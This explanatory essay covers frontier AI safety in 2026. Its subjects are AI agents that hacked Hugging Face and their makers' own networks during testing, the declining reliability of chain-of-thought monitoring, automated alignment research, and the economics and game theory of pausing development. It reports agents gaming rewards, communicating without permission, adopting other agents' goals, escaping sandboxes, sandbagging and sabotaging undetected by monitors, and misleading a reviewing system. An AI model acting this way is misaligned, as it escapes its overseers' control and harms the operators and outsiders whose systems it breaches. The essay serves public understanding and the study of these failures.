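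The company traces the behaviour to four patterns: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Its own training had encouraged some of this. During one run, agents probed their surroundings for shortcuts more and more often, and the scoring sometimes rewarded them. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

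Some of the agents described the attack as unethical in their reasoning and took no part. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, observes in *An Alien Mind* that the agents followed a rule against manipulating people even while they broke into computers. He says this illustrates the fundamental difficulty of alignment, which is that a model learns values in training situations and nobody can be sure how it will apply them in new ones.

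Staff had warnings before July. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, and a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and testing in which a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to halt the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks. The Alabama attorney general's office has subpoenaed the company, and attorneys general in other states have asked it to preserve documents.

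A sceptic could blame all this on a badly run experiment, since OpenAI had set the models to attack software and had left off many of the safeguards that surround its public products. The company later found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software in place. That is reassuring for people who use ChatGPT, but less so about laboratories, because the newest and strongest models run there first, in tests like this one.

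In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei describes the incidents outside OpenAI, including at his own company, as similar but less severe. He grants that the July attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he worries that a group of more capable agents with the same misalignment might be able to take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months' time. This worry deserves less weight than the account of what happened.

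In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, which they define as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The July incident does not meet that definition because OpenAI stopped the agents. But the company now says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

### Reading a model's reasoning

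Many frontier models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and a second AI system can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki calls this monitoring OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work. The company rewards a model for its results and tries never to reward or punish the reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there.

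The July incident is some evidence that the method works. OpenAI already had useful monitors but was not running them on those tests. It claims that its current monitors would have caught the activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This probably slightly overstates how well the monitors would have done at the time, because OpenAI had used the incident to improve them before making the claim.

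Monitoring a model's reasoning is becoming less effective, however. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra, in which the company acknowledges "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages inside innocent-looking text, and it stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which it had told the model to hide.

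Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Finally, they have become much smarter even without written reasoning, so monitoring their text reveals less of what they can do. He hopes researchers can overcome these problems, but none of the causes is specific to Astra, and further progress could easily strengthen all of them.

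OpenAI says that Astra is nevertheless better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But the count depends on what the monitor can detect, and a model that reveals less of its reasoning might draw fewer flags even if it misbehaves just as often.

Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His judgement carries some weight because he has seen unreleased results and slowing down would hurt his employer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

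### Keeping models secure

Security requires both keeping intruders away from a model and keeping the model within its bounds. In July, OpenAI had trouble containing its agents and, as a result, keeping intruders out. The agents attacked the company's own network, gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure, and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the tool OpenAI uses to watch for attacks. The company has since introduced stricter isolation, encrypted saved copies of its models, and tightened access to their parameters.

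Safeguards against misuse have also improved, but they still fail sometimes. Bengio and colleagues report that tricking models into giving harmful answers has become harder, though users can still do it on occasion. OpenAI says Astra resists such tricks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A failure of the safeguards would therefore do more harm than before.

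None of this helps once a developer has published a model's parameters. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and its safeguards are easier to remove. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to match the capabilities of its July agents soon. Pachocki says there is only a short time to use the best available models to improve the security of critical systems.

### AI systems as safety researchers

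The best evidence that safety research might keep up is that AI systems can now do some of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known failures in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and posted the result for the others to build on.

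On each benchmark, a method's score is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

(score after training − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks per failure and combined the shares of the gap closed with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the corresponding root. An agent therefore cannot succeed by fixing one benchmark and neglecting another. If a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average is 60 per cent but its geometric mean is zero.

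For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size and held in nearly all of the automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But the improvements were partial. When Chen and colleagues used sycophancy to test which parts of their system mattered, the complete system closed only 23 to 29 per cent of the gap.

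Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas of their own. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers tackled, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen's team acknowledges that the contest was unequal, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150. But an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so a laboratory can afford the extra attempts.

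Another experiment comes closer to what laboratories would need, a weaker model that can align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. It is unknown whether the method would work across a wider gap.

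The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most cases the cheating was harmless, with an agent resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope that it would score higher by chance. In eight cases, though, an agent tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. Chen and colleagues caught these cases with a monitor, but note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Pachocki argues more broadly that stronger models help safety research. He writes that progress on alignment has usually come together with general progress, and that chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only once models could reason in writing. He also thinks defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to protect against other AI. He calls this the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, but he does not think it justifies racing.

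How far automation can close the gap depends on whether the most important safety problems can be tested. Agents can try dozens of ideas in a weekend, but they need a good benchmark to measure improvement against. Chen and colleagues say that some failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that others may appear only during days of work. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, and METR's November results suggest that models are still poor at designing evaluations.

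In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike, himself an optimist, warns that alignment being solvable doesn't mean it has been solved. Greenblatt has written that international coordination and significant investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7 per cent, an optimistic estimate that assumes a good deal of political will.

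Anthropic's rating of the catastrophic risk from its models as "low" is also compatible with Pachocki's warning, because the rating covers existing models and his warning is about what happens if companies keep scaling.

### What outsiders have checked

METR's agreement with Anthropic's "low" rating is a real outside check, but it covers one company's models on one date.

Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. They therefore examined how the agents behaved during the attack, but not the warnings missed in May and June. For those, the public relies mainly on OpenAI's own account, which the company says the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers helped to validate.

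OpenAI's claims that Astra is better aligned and that its reasoning is harder to monitor both rest on the company's own tests. The second claim is easier to believe because it makes the product look worse. The findings on automated research come from a team of three, two of whom are affiliated with Anthropic, and the agents were Anthropic's models. But the team has published its code and benchmarks, so other researchers can repeat the work on the small models.

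According to METR, a thorough investigation would require investigators to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested requiring it by law after sufficiently severe incidents. Pachocki, too, wants outside auditors or public bodies to enforce safety standards. But Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, points out that OpenAI has worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in several states, Axios reports.

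## Why companies keep accelerating, and what happened when they paused

Despite Pachocki's warning about scaling at maximum speed, OpenAI and its rivals have kept building more capable models. The usual explanation is that none of them can risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

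### The competitive trap

Suppose companies A and B must each choose between slowing down and racing. The numbers below rate the outcome for each company, counting profit, safety and anything else it cares about. A's number comes first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B slows, company A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better for A whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although both could have had 3 by slowing. Promises don't help, because a company that believes its rival's promise gains by breaking its own. Someone else has to change the payoffs, for instance a regulator that fines a company that races while the other slows.

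But a company that races with a dangerous technology may also harm itself. Suppose this risk cuts a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5. If its rival slows, a company now prefers to slow too, because it gets 3 instead of 2.5. If its rival races, the company still prefers to race, because it gets 2 instead of 1. Game theorists call this an assurance game: mutual slowing and mutual racing are both stable, because neither company gains by changing course alone.

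How much trust does mutual slowing need? If A thinks that B will slow with probability *p*, its expected payoffs are:

- slowing: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*
- racing: 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*

Slowing is better only when *p*, the chance that the rival slows, is above two-thirds. A company that wants everyone to slow down will still race if it thinks its rival has a 60 per cent chance of slowing. With the original payoffs, it will race however much it trusts its rival, because racing always scores exactly one point more than slowing.

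More rivals make this harder. If one rival can spoil a slowdown by racing ahead, and each of four rivals has an independent 90 per cent chance of slowing, the chance that all four slow is about 66 per cent, just short of the threshold.

The evidence somewhat favours the assurance game, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. In a statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards. In a prisoner's dilemma, that knowledge would not change its choice, because racing would be its best option whatever the others did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, which implies that it sees the risk from its own AI as a reason not to race.

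This evidence is mostly statements, which can't show which of the two games the companies are playing. In both games, a company gains when its rival slows, so it has a reason to praise joint restraint. Better evidence would be a company that slowed down after learning that its rivals had, but no company has yet faced that choice.

### Formal models of a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety level. The fastest team wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

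A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone's capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by a margin *d*. The leader chooses a safety level *s*. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is then roughly its expected score. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It prefers to hold back as long as

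*s* ≤ *d* / *e*

The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this condition, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.4. Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, because the leader's margin over the next team tends to shrink.

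Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information could also increase the danger, because teams that know they are in a close race cut more corners than teams that are guessing. In one example, two teams have full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own strength or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If both strengths are public, the average safety level falls to one-third, the same as the average lead.

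But real companies know how good their own models are, so the practical question is what happens when they publish that information. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, written with rival states in mind, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that the effect of information on risk depends on the conditions of the race.

In the two-team version of Armstrong's model, publishing what each team privately knows about itself can make the outcome more or less safe. When enmity is 0.5, it raises the winner's average safety level from 0.44 to 0.58. When enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2, it lowers the average from 0.67 to 0.58. OpenAI published information of this kind in November, when it released its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It hopes the figures will support common standards, but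 its rivals can also use them to see how close they are.

The conclusions depend on some severe simplifications. They assume that one race has one winner, that a disaster is total, and that each increase in safety reduces speed by the same amount. They also assume that companies cannot see a rival slow down and do the same, as companies that compete repeatedly can. The most realistic assumption is that safety reduces speed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute used for the inference it covers. That is a substantial increase, but far from the all-or-nothing sacrifice that would make safety hopeless.

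### Money, shareholders and antitrust law

Frontier companies commit to data centres and chips long before they know what the resulting models will earn. Chips lose value as better ones appear, so a company that leaves them idle still bears most of the cost. Companies also need each new model to earn enough to justify the last round of spending and attract funding for the next.

So much money is now invested in AI that its fortunes affect people who have never used the products. According to Axios, roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and a third of the country's wealth depends on those shares. A government considering a slowdown would have to take into account a fall in pensions and household savings.

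Anthropic also acquired public shareholders when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. It raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Eleven days later it announced that it would delay training its next model, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. One day's trading cannot show why investors bought, and they may have thought the delay too short to matter, but they did not respond by selling off the stock. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit.

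Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more responsible. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company adopts a responsible practice and attracts good staff because of it, which prompts its rivals to copy the practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, and OpenAI's decision to match that pledge fits this account.

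The blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, which encourages others to race too, and that the standards it sets are still far too low. He adds that neither company has delivered the full access it promised. Amodei concedes part of the objection, writing that the strategy works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Leading by example probably does spread practices that rivals can adopt with little sacrifice, but slowing down is a large sacrifice, and a rival that refuses to slow down gains an advantage.

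Antitrust law is an obstacle to companies agreeing to slow down together. A company may slow down on its own, but in the United States the Sherman Act of 1890 restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to hold back pollution-control equipment, and they settled. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. The court refused to accept this as a defence and left it to Congress to make exceptions.

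Neither case settles whether a joint AI slowdown would be illegal. Courts often allow competitors to agree on safety standards, and a slowdown ordered by Congress would be much easier to defend legally. But the uncertainty gives lawyers good reason to keep rival executives from making private deals. It may also explain the careful wording of Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which supports a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing.

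### From a pledge to a conditional offer

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities surpassed its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. In the revised policy, Anthropic argues that the world might be "less safe" if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections.

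The argument is sound if the other companies are certain to race, because a lone pause would then put less careful companies ahead. But it leaves out the value of an unconditional pledge in an assurance game. A rival that is sure Anthropic will slow down prefers to slow down too, because its payoff is 3 rather than 2.5. By withdrawing its pledge, Anthropic gave its rivals less reason to expect restraint.

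On 4 June, Anthropic made a conditional offer in its report *When AI Builds Itself*, which called for a global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* explains that the leading laboratories would all have to take part, and that there would have to be a credible way to show that they had slowed.

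The report met with skepticism. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed for its stock market listing on 1 June, three days before the report, and released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. The analyst Holger Mueller wondered whether the company wanted to freeze its rivals in place. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused it of seeking government protection for its position. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the report was a genuine call to slow down.

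Anthropic offered to slow down if others did, and made no promise about what it would do while they carried on, so the new releases do not prove bad faith. But the offer had no terms that anyone could accept. Anthropic named no capability level that would trigger a slowdown and no method of checking compliance beyond a loose comparison with missile treaties. The Fudan analysis describes the company's own willingness to take part as vague.

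Amodei has since made the position less clear. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he also argued strongly for a slower pace. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. His answer would show whether he rejects a pause only because he expects others to cheat.

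### What the companies stopped

The two companies did slow parts of their work in 2026, without waiting for each other. The table lists the main interruptions to training. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Company and period | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What continued |
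|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Faulty training tasks | Changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks | About a month | Testing and repair of existing tasks |
| OpenAI, July to August | The Hugging Face attack and early results on Astra | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Smaller-scale training and evaluation |
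| Anthropic, August | Break-ins by Claude models during tests | Outside cyber evaluations; higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | Lower-risk training |
| OpenAI, September | A research model's escape to the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | Security testing with AI agents |
| Anthropic, from November | No incident; a higher safety standard | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

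Anthropic's April freeze attracted the least attention but may be the most instructive. The company was producing training tasks faster than its staff could check them, and some of those tasks rewarded the model for cheating. In February it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing the model write notes to an imaginary reviewer. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use and fixed them before returning the tasks to training. Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents, and that the flaws it missed contributed to the incidents that did occur.

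Claude models nevertheless broke into real computer systems during testing, and in August Anthropic paused its riskier training. It was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company said it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which models run. The article also reports that Anthropic stopped developing new features and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic's own post says this effort began in the spring, before the July disclosures, and that most teams had finished by early summer. The effort was therefore a precaution, though coverage of the August pause could easily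 make it look like a response to the break-ins.

OpenAI acted partly under a rule it had written in advance. On 7 August it said it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, and its Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards before work could continue normally. The company paused Astra workloads that did not meet the new security standard. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

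OpenAI supports this with a test based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests without its usual protections, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, so the summer pause can account for only part of the improvement.

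The September pause was shorter and broader. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of how it used the time. Teams of AI agents tried to escape the company's research environments, and some succeeded by exploiting unknown software flaws and badly configured services. OpenAI then fixed these weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions.

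One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on, so the exercise also helped people outside the company. But OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agent actions from monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

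The companies also held back some finished models. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By the end of November, OpenAI already had GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated "High" for its ability to improve AI systems. Anthropic, which had limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, has put off the general release of some newer models until its safeguards against misuse improve.

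### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's latest delay is the most interesting case because no accident forced it. The company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, are following. Anthropic has also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

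Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and between about a tenth and a quarter of the 6 to 12 months he gives as the usual gap with Chinese developers. The actual loss should be smaller because smaller-scale research will continue, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Researchers can look for better methods and apply them when training starts.

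A second measure is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into greater capabilities. Safety and security teams may use it as soon as the company approves it for internal work, which gives them a short head start.

The brake is weak, though. Time horizons have recently doubled in four months, and two weeks is only about a ninth of that. Capability researchers can also keep using the previous model in the meantime. According to the Spanish-language site Diario TI, Amodei admits that 14 days is far less than the 60 to 90 he proposes for legislation, and he presents all of these measures as experiments that Anthropic may change. A rival deciding whether to slow down therefore cannot rely on them for long.

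### How hard the test was

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down voluntarily more than once, then restarted without obvious lasting damage. This contradicts the common claim, made by technology analyst Rob Enderle in the Fudan analysis, that economic and national security pressures prevent the main developers from doing so. OpenAI says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but the company remained at the frontier.

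These were fairly easy tests of restraint, however. In the first table, a company that slows alone gets the worst payoff. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back training, so neither was entirely alone, although neither had made its pause conditional on the other's. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, three days before Anthropic published its account, and released Astra the following week.

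Most of the pauses also immediately benefited the companies that made them. If agents are breaking out of a company's systems, repairing those systems protects the company's secrets and spares it further lawsuits and investigations. A company would do some of this even if it cared only about itself. A long slowdown to let alignment research or legislation catch up would be different, because the company would bear most of the burden while everyone shared the benefit. Only Anthropic's November delay comes close to that, and the company was unusually well placed to make it, with $81 billion in new capital and models improving about twice as fast as before.

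Trust between the companies probably rose less than one might expect from the number of pauses. Each company chose what to stop and when to resume, and outsiders learned of it mainly from the company's own statements, sometimes weeks later. Companies can take even longer to disclose accidents. KTVU notes that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May, and that Google revealed this in September, only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. A competitor therefore has little evidence of whether the others will slow down, and in the assurance game it needs to be at least two-thirds sure that they will before it slows down itself.

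Anthropic will face a harder test in January if its safety work is behind schedule, because it will then have to decide whether to keep its largest training run on hold while OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers carry on.

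## What extra time would buy and what it would cost

Most of the pauses of 2026 were short and had an obvious purpose, such as fixing the flaws that had let agents escape. A longer slowdown needs a better explanation of how people would use the time.

Amodei thinks nobody had a good use for extra time in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's letter asked for a six-month pause. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compares slowing down to work on their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them even a year or two more before models reach critical capabilities, and they spent it on alignment.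 The public would also get more time to decide how to use the technology.

He is probably right about today's models, since OpenAI could not have learned from a 2023 model that agents pick up goals from one another. His verdict on 2023 is less convincing, because the letter also called for regulators, liability rules and the tracking of large pools of compute. Governments did not need a capable model to study before working on these, and if they had started in 2023, they might have had rules in force by the summer of 2026.

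The figure of a year or two is also a guess. People who want an immediate halt point out that nobody knows at what capability models become dangerous, so nobody knows how much time is left or how much is enough. A plan to keep building until the models are as informative as possible, and then stop, works only if developers know where the danger begins, stop before it, and can be sure no one else carries on. A pause with a fixed end date may also end before anyone has solved the problem.

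This is a good argument for tying a halt to conditions rather than to a date, but a weaker one for halting now. If researchers can only study some failures in models stronger than today's, a halt that lasts until alignment is solved might never end.

Alignment may not be enough either. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whoever or whatever wields it. A fully obedient system could do enormous damage on behalf of a dictator or a doomsday cult. He worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods a small group could use to cause a catastrophe, and expects superintelligence to speed up their discovery.

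Extra time can help society defend against some recipes for catastrophe. Nielsen notes that whether a pathogen is ruinous depends on how many people are already immune, and that a missile shield matters more if it comes before the missiles. Extra years are therefore useful if people use them to work on vaccines and computer security as well as alignment. But he thinks there may be recipes that no defence can stop, and for those the only protection is not to develop the technology that leads to them.

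### State hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses a mathematical model to address the dispute over time. The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that dominates top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control, and the hazard is the monthly rate at which it occurs, given that it has not already occurred.

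The danger has two sources. State hazard comes from having a capable model in use, and it builds up with every month that the model runs. Step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability rises, however long the rise takes. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that shrinks both:

hazard = (*h* + *k* × pace) × e^(−*S*)

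Here *h* is the state hazard per month at the current capability, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, pace is the capability gained per month, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, scaled so that adding 0.69 halves the hazard.

Slowing down therefore has opposing effects. Each capable model stays at the frontier for longer, which adds state hazard, while the total hazard from the steps stays the same. But researchers also get more months to build up *S* before the most dangerous models arrive. If their work achieves nothing, slowing down increases the overall risk. In one of Gan's examples, a limit on capability research stretches the 18 months to 30, which raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research is useless.

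Adding up the monthly hazards gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

*P* is lower than *H* because a catastrophe can happen only once. Gan's full-speed scenario has a cumulative hazard of 1.39, so the probability that people lose control is 1 − e^(−1.39), or 75 per cent.

Suppose that developers stop for a year at the start of the period but continue safety research at its usual level, 5 per cent of their compute. In the model this adds 1.03 to *S*, and e^(−1.03) is 0.36, so every later hazard shrinks to 0.36 of what it would have been. The cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.50, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 39 per cent. This ignores the hazard during the year itself. Gan includes it and gets 40 per cent, which is only slightly higher because the AI model in use that year is still fairly weak.

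A baseline 25 per cent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.29. A year of research cuts the hazard to 0.10, which corresponds to a 10 per cent chance. The table repeats the calculation for a 10 per cent baseline and for a second year, again ignoring hazard during the delay.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Cumulative hazard | After one extra year | After two extra years |
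|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.39 | 39% | 16% |
| 25% | 0.29 | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 4% | 1% |

The proportional fall in hazard is the same in every row, but the first year of delay lowers the estimated risk by 36 percentage points for a person who starts from 75 per cent and by about 6 for one who starts from 10 per cent. Two people can therefore agree about how well safety research works and still disagree about whether a year's delay is worth it.

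### Judgements, not estimates

These inputs are all judgements rather than measurements. The 75 per cent comes from the AI Futures Project, which wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Gan also cites much lower figures. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 per cent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent.

The evidence for the 0.36 is even weaker, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project had guessed that the risk would fall from 75 to about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treated that regime as equivalent to a one-year pause and chose the productivity of safety research that would produce the 40 per cent. The calculation above therefore reproduces that guess and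 is not evidence that a year would help this much.

The model is still useful for finding out what the answer depends on. With Gan's numbers and the same 75 per cent baseline, how developers use the year matters about as much as having it. Gan assumes that half of all learning about safety needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns from studying the models it already runs, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety. If the company gives all its compute to customers during the year, the chance of catastrophe is 56 per cent. If it keeps safety research at its usual 5 per cent of compute, the chance is 39 per cent. If it moves the idle capability researchers' compute to safety, the chance is 14 per cent, or 15 per cent once the hazard during the year is included.

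But compute is a poor substitute for time. Devoting every chip to safety would give it 20 times its usual share of compute but make learning only 2.7 times as fast.

The date of the pause also matters, and the model makes Amodei's point about 2023 more precise. Waiting can be better than pausing at once if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if lessons from weak models stop applying to strong ones. Gan tests both conditions. If research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months, pausing at the start is still best. If half of the knowledge fades as capability rises, waiting two months is better, but by a negligible 0.03 points. A substantial delay is better only if both conditions hold, in which case the best date is month nine and the pause leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 30.

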